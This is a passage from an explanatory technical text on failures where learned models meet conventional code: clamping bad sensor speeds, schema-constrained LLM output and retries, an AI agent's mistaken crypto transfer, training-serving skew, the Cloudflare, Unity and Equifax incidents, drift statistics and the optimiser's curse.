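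The fault would also have been easy to miss in testing, because it occurred only when a car had just come out of one of two parking modes and then met traffic. The remedy restored communication between the chips, but Tesla mentions no new check on the speeds themselves. Unless it added one without reporting it, another fault that produced negative speeds could have had the same effect.

### A negative speed clamped to zero

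A common defence against impossible values is *clamping*, which replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. An invented example shows how this can fail. (It is not a reconstruction of Tesla's code, which is not public.)

One car follows another at a distance of 30 metres, both travelling at 25 metres per second. From one image, a network estimates the leading car's forward speed as −5 metres per second. The programmer assumed that cars ahead never drive backwards, so the code clamps negative speeds to zero.

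| What the code does with −5 m/s | Speed it uses | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it unchanged | −5 m/s | 30 m/s | 1.0 s |
| Clamps it to zero | 0 m/s | 25 m/s | 1.2 s |
| Holds the last good value | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | None |

If emergency braking starts whenever the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds, the car brakes hard whether or not the code clamps a speed of −5 to zero. Clamping also hides the error. A later check might have caught the −5, but zero describes a stopped car in the lane, which is what emergency braking is for.

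Clamping is safe when the nearest permitted value means almost the same as the bad one. For example, a score of 1.0000001 caused by rounding can become 1. Even then, NaN can still get through. In Python, max(0, NaN) returns 0 but max(NaN, 0) returns NaN, so whether the clamp works depends on the order of the arguments.

A better check here is the rate of change of speed. Going from 25 to −5 metres per second in a tenth of a second takes a deceleration of 300 m/s², about thirty times what a car can achieve by braking. The code can reject that reading and keep using the last good one.

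A held speed reading can quickly become wrong. Suppose the leading driver brakes at 8 m/s² just as the bad readings begin. After half a second, the leading car is 1 metre closer than the code calculates. After two seconds, it is 16 metres closer and travelling at 9 m/s, while the code still uses 25 m/s. A held value therefore needs an expiry time, after which the code treats the speed as unknown.

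The rate check must also account for the time spent holding the old value. When a correct reading of 9 m/s arrives, it differs from the held value by 16 m/s. If the code divides that difference by the two seconds since the last good reading, it gets a believable 8 m/s². If it divides by the usual tenth of a second instead, it gets 160 m/s² and continues to reject correct readings.

### Forcing a language model to follow a schema

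Detectors return arrays of numbers, which the receiving code seldom fails to parse. Language models return text, and programs usually request it as JSON, a text format with named fields, such as {"price": 4.98}. The program describes the fields and their types in a *schema*.

*Schema-constrained generation*, also known as constrained decoding, enforces the schema while the model is writing. The model scores every possible next token, and ordinary code then removes the tokens that would break the schema before the program picks one. *ChopChop* (2025) gives the rule in general form. If Φ is the test that the finished text must pass, and ω is the text so far, the code keeps ω only if

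completable(ω, Φ) = there is some continuation ω′ for which Φ(ωω′) is true

Suppose a model is reading a receipt and has written `{"price":`. It gives a quotation mark a score of 0.7, the digit 4 a score of 0.2 and a dollar sign a score of 0.1. The schema requires a number, so the code removes the quotation mark and the dollar sign, leaving only the 4.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. The share of outputs that matched the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% by model without the constraint, and was 100% for every model with it. On a receipt task, two models had written prices as text or with a dollar sign, and the constraint raised their accuracy from 0 to 1.

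Other errors remained because the schema allowed them. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without the constraint, since the schema required at least one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks from the automatic scoring, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Fourteen handmade tasks are a small test, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same pattern on a standard benchmark of function calls. For the Llama and Mistral models tested, which already wrote valid calls every time, the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5, so about two thirds of the gain in valid calls did not improve accuracy.

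Like the clamp, the constraint can turn an obvious problem into an ordinary but misleading value. Suppose the receipt is unreadable, and the model would write "unknown" with a score of 0.9. The schema permits only a number, so the code removes that option and picks the most likely digit, perhaps 0. The receiving code then treats the item as free. A schema that also permits "null", JSON's marker for a missing value, avoids this if the receiving code handles null properly.

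*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a rigid schema leaves a small model no room to write out intermediate steps. It calls the worrying result "wrong answer, valid schema".

Software that constrains a model's output to a schema can still let invalid output through. If the output reaches a length limit, it may stop halfway through an object, because the software ensures only that a valid ending exists. The software may also not support every feature of the schema. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which a widely used tool, XGrammar, accepted complete JSON that broke the original schema. These came from a deliberate search for such cases, so the number doesn't show how often users would encounter one.

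A schema can include some checks on meaning, such as a minimum price. Researchers are extending these constraints, although *AGDecode* (2026) notes that constraints on meaning are much more complex and slower to apply. Many checks depend on several fields at once, and programmers normally leave those to ordinary code that runs after the model finishes.

### Validating the output and trying again

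Conventional code that checks a model's output usually asks the model again when a check fails. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested this loop with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, without constrained generation. The program put the schema in the prompt, validated each answer, and retried up to three times, adding the validation error to the conversation each time. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

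If attempts failed independently at that 28% rate, four in a row would fail only 0.6% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because the cause is often still there on the next attempt. On one set of questions, a run had three steps and so needed at least three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

In the most common failure, with 681 cases, the model wrapped its JSON in the punctuation that marks a code block in a chat window, and the parser rejected it. Only 48.0% of these answers were valid once Verma removed the wrapping. Most of the others had a field that was too long. The parser's error message didn't mention this second fault, so a model could correct the wrapping and fail again. Removing the wrapping before validation would let the message report the second fault, but Verma did not test whether better messages lead to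 better retries.

Sometimes the schema was partly at fault. It required every identifier to begin with a letter, and one GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address. The name "building_888_7th_avenue" would have been valid, but the model had not been told to prefer it to any other valid name. Constrained generation could have forced the identifier to start with a letter, but two runs could still have chosen different identifiers, and a program needs them to be the same to match records.

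### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave all its holdings of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger who had asked for about $320. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* identifies the agent's developer as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. He built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework that connects a language model to tools, and gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name, LOBSTAR, and sent the wallet 5% of the supply.

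Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash gives this sequence:

1. The agent's conversation came to include a *tool call*, a request to run a program, whose name was more than 200 characters long. Pash doesn't know why.
2. The company that served the model rejected the over-long name. The call was already in the saved transcript, so every later request failed too.
3. OpenClaw normally shortens a long conversation by having the model summarise it, after first prompting the model to save important facts to files. The summary needed a successful request to the model, so it failed with the same error. The saving step never ran.
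4. Pash started a new session. The agent's files survived, but the only note of the 52 million tokens it already held was in the lost conversation.
5. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up its habit of buying LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money, but not the earlier balance.
6. When the stranger asked for 4 SOL for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It took all 52 million tokens to be the new purchase and sent them.

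The error was using the balance as the amount bought, which should have been calculated by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. No check on the number alone would have caught this, because the balance was correct, current and in the right unit.

An X user called Branch had already proposed a different explanation, which HodlFM (2026) reprints. According to Branch, the agent mixed up decimal places and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of the intended 52,439, which were worth about 4 SOL. ForkLog describes the supposed error as a misreading of a "raw" response from an interface. Solana stores amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so the network stores one token as 1,000,000. Code that assumed nine decimal places would send a thousand times too much. Branch attributed the nine places to the dollar-backed token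 USDC, which has six on Solana. SOL does have nine, so the mix-up is possible.

Pash's explanation is more convincing. The agent sent everything it had, and Branch's theory requires that a thousand times the intended gift happened to equal the wallet's whole balance. A thousandth of the transfer also matches the value of 4 SOL only loosely, since valuations of the transfer ranged from $250,000, in the agent's own post, to about $450,000, making a thousandth worth between $250 and $450. Pash could also read the agent's logs, while Branch worked from the public transaction. However, Pash's account is a reconstruction, and the set-up that failed was his own.

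The often-quoted loss is a paper value. HodlFM puts the tokens at $441,788 by multiplying their number by the market price at the time. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, or 9% of that, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. According to Pash, the wallet itself ended the weekend with more than $300,000, largely from trading fees that the publicity generated.

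The name limit worked, but only after the bad name had entered a permanent record. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), dated the day after the transfer, describe a fix that checks a tool name's length, and whether the tool exists, before saving the name. The same release stopped large whole numbers in tool calls from being rounded. Software that stores every number in the common 64-bit floating-point format can change 9,007,199,254,740,993 to 9,007,199,254,740,992, which may identify someone else's account.

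Neither fix would have stopped the agent from misreading its balance. A cap on the value of a single gift would have blocked the transfer under either explanation, much as order-size limits block oversized orders from trading programs.

### How often language models and code fail together

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They counted a problem as an integration failure only if changing how the components interact could reduce it, without retraining the model or patching a library. They filtered the projects' issue reports down to about 3,000, confirmed 320 defects by hand, and searched every application for the patterns they had found. They identified 546 defects in 18 patterns, and 77 of the 100 applications had more than three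 types of defect.

In 26 applications, the model returned output in a format the rest of the program couldn't use. Eighty-three applications failed to check the format of what they sent to the model. In one program, h2oGPT, the finance module required JSON, but the model sometimes returned a different notation, which crashed the decoder. At other times the JSON decoded properly, but a price had no dollar sign or a timestamp was in the wrong format.

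The team also gave 1,534 requests to DB-GPT, which turns plain language into database queries. Of the queries it generated, 24% had syntax errors. Simple rules or a retry with the error message could have fixed 26.9% of those, leaving about 18% of all requests with a broken query. These applications used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably have lower error rates, but a better model doesn't add the checks missing from the surrounding code.

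In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 bug reports and code samples from agents built on language models. Errors in parsing the model's output made up 3.6% of the bugs on the question site Stack Overflow and 0.5% of those on the code-sharing site GitHub. These percentages are far lower than Shao and colleagues' but not directly comparable, because Shao and colleagues counted applications with at least one such defect, while Islam and colleagues counted individual bugs. Islam and colleagues also suggest that developers meet parsing errors early and fix them before publishing their code.

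Crashes accounted for 60.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and incorrect output for 16.6%. Only 1.6% were silent failures, in which the agent didn't do its task and left no record of failing. Developers can't report failures they don't notice, so the true share of silent failures is probably higher. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 1,026 defects in which crashes (31.8%) and wrong behaviour (30.7%) were about equally common.

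Tan and colleagues collected 146 real defects to test a tool for locating them, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each kind is. One of the defects was a fault in the other direction, from code to model. When no tool had returned a result, the agent framework AutoGen sent the model's provider an empty list in a field the provider didn't accept, and the provider rejected the whole request. The error message pointed to the line that made the request, but the mistake was in the code that handled empty lists.

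In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 692 open-source systems for nine risky habits, including using a model's answer without requiring a structured format. They found at least one habit in 73.5% of the systems. The tool is correct in 91.3% of the cases it flags and finds 71.8% of the cases that exist. The nine habits also include leaving the model version or the randomness setting unspecified, so the 73.5% figure measures careless integration in general and is weak evidence of how many systems misread an output.

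### Choosing a response

| Response | Works well for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | A small overshoot past a limit | The limit has a meaning of its own, such as "stopped" |
| Reject | Code that can handle a missing value | The code treats "missing" as "nothing there" |
| Retry | A module whose answers vary, with time to spare | The cause persists, or the first attempt already had an effect |
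| Hold the last good value | Short gaps in a quantity that changes slowly | The gap outlasts the value |

Retrying suits language models better than detectors. A detector normally returns the same output for the same picture, and at ten pictures a second the program can wait for the next one instead. If the output triggered a payment, the program must check whether the payment went through before retrying.

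One program may need several of these responses. *Transcript hygiene*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes how the framework now cleans up a conversation before sending it back to a model. It drops tool calls that have no arguments. It rewrites tool call identifiers for the provider Mistral, which accepts only identifiers made of nine letters or digits. For OpenAI's models, it replaces a missing tool result with the word "aborted". Rewriting an identifier is harmless as long as the call and its result still match, but rewriting a payment amount would be reckless. The word "aborted" is much safer than a zero or an empty result, because the model can't mistake it for data.

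Programmers also have to decide how much of an output to reject. In the example of the two cars, the network got the speed wrong but the distance right. If the code discarded the whole detection because the speed was impossible, the planner would treat the lane as empty when there was a car 30 metres ahead. The code should discard only the speed and keep the rest of the detection.

Clamping, rejecting, retrying or holding a value keeps the system running, which can hide the original fault for days, as in the incidents Paul and Nandy collected. Tesla learned of its negative speeds from customers. A counter that records each of these responses adds almost no overhead, and if the count rose suddenly after a software update, engineers would have a reason to investigate before customers complained.

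## Upstream data changes that reach a model unnoticed

Conventional code prepares the data that a learned model receives. It fetches records, converts units, fills in missing values and resizes pictures, and each number it passes on is called a *feature*. If someone changes this code, or a database it reads from, the model can start receiving different numbers even though the model itself hasn't changed.

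### Changes in the world and changes in the software

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's chance of default partly from income. One month, the average income in the data falls by a tenth. There may be a recession, in which case the data is correct and applicants are earning less. Or a programmer may have started subtracting tax from the income figure, which would lower the average even if applicants' earnings hadn't changed.

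The remedies are nearly opposite. In a recession, retraining the model on recent data may help. After an accidental change to the software, retraining fits the model to faulty data, so the model will go wrong again when someone fixes the code.

A replay can separate the two. Engineers take applications saved last year and run them through both the old code and the new. A recession can't change what somebody earned last year, so if the two versions produce different incomes, the software has changed. This requires saved raw records and a working copy of the old code. (Somebody can also alter the model's own parameters while the inputs stay correct, as happened at the trading firm Two Sigma.)

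### Where training and use come apart

*Training-serving skew* is a shift caused by software that prepares data differently in live use than in training. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes two usual sources. Training records can contain information from after the decision, or different programs can compute the same feature for training and for live use.

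Very small differences between two such programs can matter. For example, a model that detects money laundering might use the number of payments an account has made in the past 24 hours. If the training program counts the payment under examination and the live program doesn't, an account's first payment has a count of 1 in training but 0 in live use, a value that never appeared in the training data.

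*KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a design for a system of this kind, prevents the mismatch by defining each of its 29 features once. The window for a payment at time t runs from t − W up to but not including t, so it excludes the payment itself. Three compilers turn each definition into programs for historical data, streams and live scoring, and tests check that the three programs agree.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) states that shared code guarantees identical transformations in training and use. That is true only if everything the code reads also stays the same. Even when every program is correct, a live value can be out of date because a stream of events has fallen behind.

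Image software causes a subtler kind of skew. A network usually needs pictures of a fixed size, and different packages calculate the new pixels differently. *SysNoise* (2023) trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on pictures resized in one way and then tested it on pictures resized in others:

| Resizer used in the test | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear (as in training) | 76.6% |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 75.3% |
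| Pillow, nearest pixel | 72.2% |
| OpenCV, nearest pixel | 72.1% |

The first two rows use nominally the same method, so a programmer who swapped one package for the other might not think of it as a change. The swap can add 12 errors per thousand pictures, which nobody would notice without labelled data.

Changing the image resizer lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN, an object detector, by up to 3.2 points from a baseline of 37.4. Average precision fell by 2.4 points when the code that computes the bounding boxes followed a different convention about adding one pixel. Combining every mismatch, a deliberate worst case, lowered it by 10.7 points.

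Choosing the resizer at random during training largely solved the problem. The classifier then scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six resizers tested, although its score with the original one fell by 0.4 points. With a method that automatically adjusts a model to the data it is receiving, changing the resizer lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 4.67 points, compared with 0.75 without the method.

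### Why no error appears

An invented default model shows why the software keeps running. It has two features, income in thousands of dollars and the number of missed payments:

z = 1 − 0.05 × income + 0.6 × missed payments

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant earns $60,000 and has missed one payment.

| What the upstream code does | Income received | z | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
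| Works as in training | 60 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Renames the income field, so the old lookup finds nothing and fills in zero | 0 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Sends dollars instead of thousands of dollars | 60,000 | −2,998.4 | 0% |

The model only multiplies and adds, so it accepts any number, and its last step maps every result to a value between 0 and 1. The lending code therefore receives a valid probability each time, but it rejects a good applicant in the second row and would approve almost anyone in the third.

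The renamed field would have caused an error if the lookup had no default value. Programmers add such defaults to keep a service running when a record is incomplete.

A wrong unit can be even harder to notice in models built from decision trees. A tree only compares income with fixed values, such as 50, so an income of 60,000 takes the same branch as an income of 60 wherever both are above the value. The scores stay in their usual range, so somebody watching for extreme scores would miss the error.

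### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A learned model gives each request a bot score, and a low score means the request probably came from a program. Customers write rules that use the score, for example to block requests that score below 30. A *feature file* lists the model's features. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to all its servers to respond to new kinds of bot.

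On 18 November 2025 this file brought down much of the network. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure through these steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database cluster. Until then, a user who asked for a list of tables saw only those in a database called "default". Now the list also included the underlying tables in a database called "r0".
2. The program that builds the feature file asked for the columns of a table called "http_requests_features". Its query named the table but not the database, so it now returned columns from both.
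3. The program wrote the duplicate rows into the file as extra features. The model normally used about 60, and the bad file contained more than 200.
4. The software on each server set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the bad file exceeded that limit.

The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's *proxy*, the program that handles each request, a customer was using. The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old version reported no error but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score therefore blocked many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

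Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling the 60 features the model used would give only 120, well within the limit. Either the duplicates must have more than tripled the number of features, or the file already held more features than the model used.

The failure was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Errors reached customers at 11:28 and an automated test caught them at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. Traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30.

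At 13:05 engineers moved two of Cloudflare's own services onto an older version of the proxy. They knew it had the same fault, but the effects were smaller. For those services, a working proxy mattered far more than correct bot scores. The old version gave bot scores of zero without reporting an error. For a shop that blocked visitors with low scores, this was as bad as the crash and harder to trace.

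Nobody had changed the query, so shared code for training and live use wouldn't have prevented this. The query's author had assumed the database would list only one set of tables, which was true until somebody improved the permissions.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare had another global outage on 5 December 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. A configuration change had again reached every server within seconds. The company published a plan later that month, and its *Code Orange* (2026) reports that engineers finished the work in April 2026.

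The plan identified two interfaces where the November failure could have stopped. The code that read the feature file could have fallen back on validated defaults instead of crashing, and the proxy could have let traffic through with a passable score when the bot module failed.

Under the new rules, a server that can't read a new file keeps the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no old file, it lets traffic through. A new tool, Snapstone, sends each configuration change to a small share of the network first, watches for problems and automatically reverses the change if it finds any. An AI reviewer also checks all code against written standards. One standard allows only tests and build scripts to use the Rust command that made the new proxy crash when it met an error.

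Cloudflare says the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is believable for the crash, since error pages are easy to count. It is less certain for the silent failure, because engineers catch a fault during a gradual release only if they are measuring something the fault changes. A file with 120 features, half of them duplicates, would have been under the limit and readable. Stopping it would take a rule that each feature appears only once, or a check on the scores.

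An old file becomes less accurate as bots change, but using one for a few hours is much better than an outage.

### Unity's advertising model

Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool helps advertisers find suitable players. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2022, Unity told investors that a fault in its own platform had made Pinpointer less accurate. It said that, separately, it had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

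The company estimated the effect at about $110 million for 2022, with roughly 60% in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The second-quarter share, about $66 million, was more than a third of what the division responsible had earned in the first quarter ($184 million).

The slow recovery helps explain the cost. A bad value in the training data can affect every prediction until somebody retrains the model, whereas a bad value in live use spoils only one. Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain and improve its models, and then wait for advertisers to spend more again. The $110 million estimate also covers products that Unity delayed because it moved staff onto the repairs, so the bad data alone cost less than that.

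Unity didn't tell investors what the platform fault was or what was wrong with the customer's data, so the incident is a better example of how much poor data can cost than of how the failure happens. The company said it was adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems, which suggests that the existing ones had not been enough.

### Equifax's fixed date

Equifax, one of the largest US credit reporting agencies, sells lenders credit scores and the *attributes* used to calculate them, such as whether somebody has ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment. The scores come from models such as FICO's, which analysts fit to data on past borrowers. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes what went wrong at Equifax in 2022.

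On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, and "test code" went live. Some scoring models then received attributes calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April according to the regulator, or 6 April according to Equifax (2022).

The order doesn't give the fixed date, but suppose it was 1 January 2022 and somebody applied for a loan on 1 April:

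| Fact about the borrower | Attribute | Correct value | Value from the fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the oldest account on 1 June 2020 | Age of oldest account | 22 months | 19 months |
| Missed a payment on 1 February 2021 | Missed a payment in the past 12 months | No | Yes |

Both errors make the borrower look riskier, and both wrong values are ordinary. The underlying records were correct, and Equifax has rightly stressed that the information in people's credit reports didn't change, but that would not have helped someone whose lender used the score.

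Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. It had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. The figures are compatible because the earlier one may include scores that shifted upwards. The CFPB found that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms. It also noted that Equifax had sold some wrong attributes directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too.

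The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) shows that the $15 million penalty also covers Equifax's handling of disputes and identity theft, so the coding error's costs are easy to overstate. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports a separate $725,000 settlement with New York, and payments from Equifax to lenders and insurers that had compensated their customers.

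The largest sum by far is a $100 million class settlement. It covers about four million people whose scores or attributes differed by any amount, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). If everybody claims, that is about $25 each before legal fees. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026). In the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax denies any wrongdoing.

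### Checking the data before the model uses it

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argued that errors in input data can cancel any gain from a better model, and that companies should treat data as a production asset. The simplest protection is a *schema check*, which compares each record with written rules. For the default model, these might be:

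- The field "income" must exist, and at most 1% of its values may be missing.
- Income must be between 1 and 2,000 (thousands of dollars).
- Each feature name must appear exactly once.

The first rule catches the renamed field, but only if the check runs before the code fills the gaps. The second catches most incomes sent in dollars. The third would have rejected Cloudflare's file. Equifax's error is harder to catch this way. With a fixed date in January, an account opened in February would have an age of −1 month. A ban on negative ages might have exposed the fault, unless other code had already clamped the age to zero.

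The next step is to compare each feature's recent values with its values in training. Useful figures include the average, the highest and lowest values, and the shares that are missing or exactly zero. These can reveal a fault even when each individual value is allowed.

### The population stability index

Banks often summarise such a comparison in one number, the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort values into bins and calculate

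PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where q is a bin's share of the training data and p is its share of recent data. If the shares haven't changed, the PSI is zero. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose one of the websites that send applications to the lender renames its income field, and a fifth of all incomes arrive as zero even though the applicants' true incomes haven't changed.

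| Income | Training share q | Recent share p | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.383 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.223 | 0.009 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | PSI = 0.085 |

The index stays below 0.1 and no alarm sounds, although one applicant in five now appears to earn nothing. The zeros have landed in the same bin as genuine low incomes. If zero had a bin of its own, with a training share of 0.1%, that bin alone would add about 1.06 to the index. (A bin that was completely empty in training would make the logarithm infinite, so programmers have to merge it with another or add a small number.)

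Now suppose that the code works properly and the lender starts advertising to students. The recent shares become 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12, and the PSI is 0.176, which raises an alarm. The change is harmless if the model is as accurate for students as for others with the same income. The fault, however, raises no alarm with these bins.

### Two-sample tests and false alarms

A *two-sample test* asks how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of each sample that is at or below x, and takes the largest gap:

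D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_training(x)|

With n training records and m recent ones, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time raises an alarm when

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 1,000 records in each sample, the limit is 0.061. In the example with the renamed field, about 20% of recent incomes are at or below zero, compared with almost none in the training data. D is therefore about 0.2, and the test easily detects the fault that the three bins missed.

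Large samples make the test too sensitive. With a million records on each side, the limit falls to 0.0019, so a shift of a fifth of a percentage point raises an alarm. The shift is probably real, but the test doesn't measure whether it matters to the model.

Testing more features produces more false alarms. With 60 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The usual correction divides the rate by the number of features, which brings that chance down to about 5% per round of tests. But a team that tests every five minutes runs 288 rounds a day and would get about 14 false alarms daily. To get only one a month, it would need a false-alarm rate of about two in a million for each test, and a test that strict will miss small faults unless the samples are large.

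Testing the model's output instead of its inputs reduces the number of tests. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared ways of detecting shifts in image data and found that two-sample tests worked best on the outputs of an already trained classifier. An output test also gives more weight to the features the model relies on. It would have detected Cloudflare's zeros at once, because every request suddenly had the same score.

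### When the inputs look normal

Sometimes the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a model for collecting debts. Rising prices or interest rates can leave borrowers less able to pay, yet the features may look as they did before. Every comparison described so far would report no change. (If only the proportion of defaulters has changed, the base-rate correction for confidence scores can help.)

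Only outcomes can reveal this, and they may arrive late. An advertiser learns within minutes whether someone clicked, but a bank has to wait until borrowers have had time to default. The review therefore accepts stability measures as an early warning, despite their limits.

Skew can also leave every summary statistic looking normal. The image resizer, for example, barely changes a picture's average brightness. The best check in such cases is to compare individual records. The live system saves the features it used, a separate program recalculates them from the raw data, and any difference beyond rounding suggests a software fault. Both programs start from the same record, so a recession or a student campaign cannot cause a false alarm.

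*Harbormaster* (2026), a system that looks for unusual ship movements, uses a related check on scores before it accepts a new model. In one drill, its developers planted a bug in the code that prepares live features. The model still passed its test on held-out data with a perfect ranking score, because that test never used the live code. A *shadow comparison*, which runs a model alongside the live system without acting on its output, then found an average score difference of 0.61, against a limit of 0.05. The drill used artificial data that guaranteed a pass on the held-out test, so it shows that a shadow comparison can catch a bug that the held-out test can't, but not how often such bugs occur.

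Comparing two calculations reveals a mistake only if their results differ. A design like KONTOGRAPH's removes accidental differences by giving every program the same definition, but if that definition contains a mistake, such as a fixed date, every program will produce the same wrong result. A team that shares its feature code therefore still needs some results calculated without it, such as attributes worked out by hand for a few dozen borrowers. The test should update the expected ages to the date of each run, because a test that also fixes today's date would miss Equifax's error.

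## Forecasts turned into trades and purchase offers

Bad data can make a forecast inaccurate, but even an unbiased forecast can lose money when code uses it to decide how much to buy. Trading firms and companies that buy homes by algorithm both turn forecasts into purchases in roughly four steps.

| Step | At a trading firm | At a home-buying company | Usually learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Predict each share's return | Predict what a home will sell for in a few months | Yes |
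| Combination | Merge several forecasts into one | Merge the estimate with staff adjustments | Sometimes, when the firm fits the weights to past data |
| Position sizing | Choose how much of each share to hold | Choose what to offer and how many homes to buy | Rarely, though the code often uses fitted estimates of risk |
| Order and limit check | Send orders and block any that break a limit | Sign contracts within a budget | The limits, almost never |

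A team normally tests the first step by averaging a model's errors over all shares or all homes. The later steps don't use all the forecasts equally, so that average can be a poor measure of the errors in the forecasts the company spends money on.

### The optimiser's curse

An *optimiser* is code that searches for the options with the highest estimated value. The options it chooses tend to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average, because a high estimate is often high partly by mistake. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

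The proof is short. Let μ be an option's true value and V its estimate, and suppose that every estimate is right on average. The optimiser chooses option c, which has the highest estimate, while option b is really the best. Then V_c is at least V_b, and μ_c is at most μ_b, so

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side averages zero because b does not depend on the errors. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can change the choice.

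Smith and Winkler's example has three options whose estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the true values are. The 2006 paper got these averages wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave the right ones:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
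|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure. More options make the curse worse. The average disappointment is 1.54 with 10 equally good options and 2.51 with 100. A trading program that ranks thousands of shares is very vulnerable to it, since most of the shares have similar prospects.

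Position sizing makes the problem worse. Suppose five shares will each return 1% on average, and a model forecasts 3%, 2%, 1%, 0% and −1%. The errors average zero. Trading costs 1.5%, so the program buys only the first two shares, in proportion to how far each forecast exceeds the cost. That puts three quarters of the money into the most overestimated share. The forecasts imply a 1.25% profit after costs, but the trades lose 0.5% on average.

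Optimisers that allow for risk can magnify errors in another way. If two shares are equally volatile and their returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula makes the position in the first share proportional to

(f₁ − ρ × f₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts. Say that ρ is 0.95. With forecasts of 1.1% for both shares, the program buys 0.56 units of each. If the forecasts are 1.0% and 1.2% instead, it bets against the first share (−1.44 units) and buys 2.56 units of the second. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in each forecast has reversed one position and more than quadrupled the other. The program takes the small difference between two very similar shares as an almost riskless profit.

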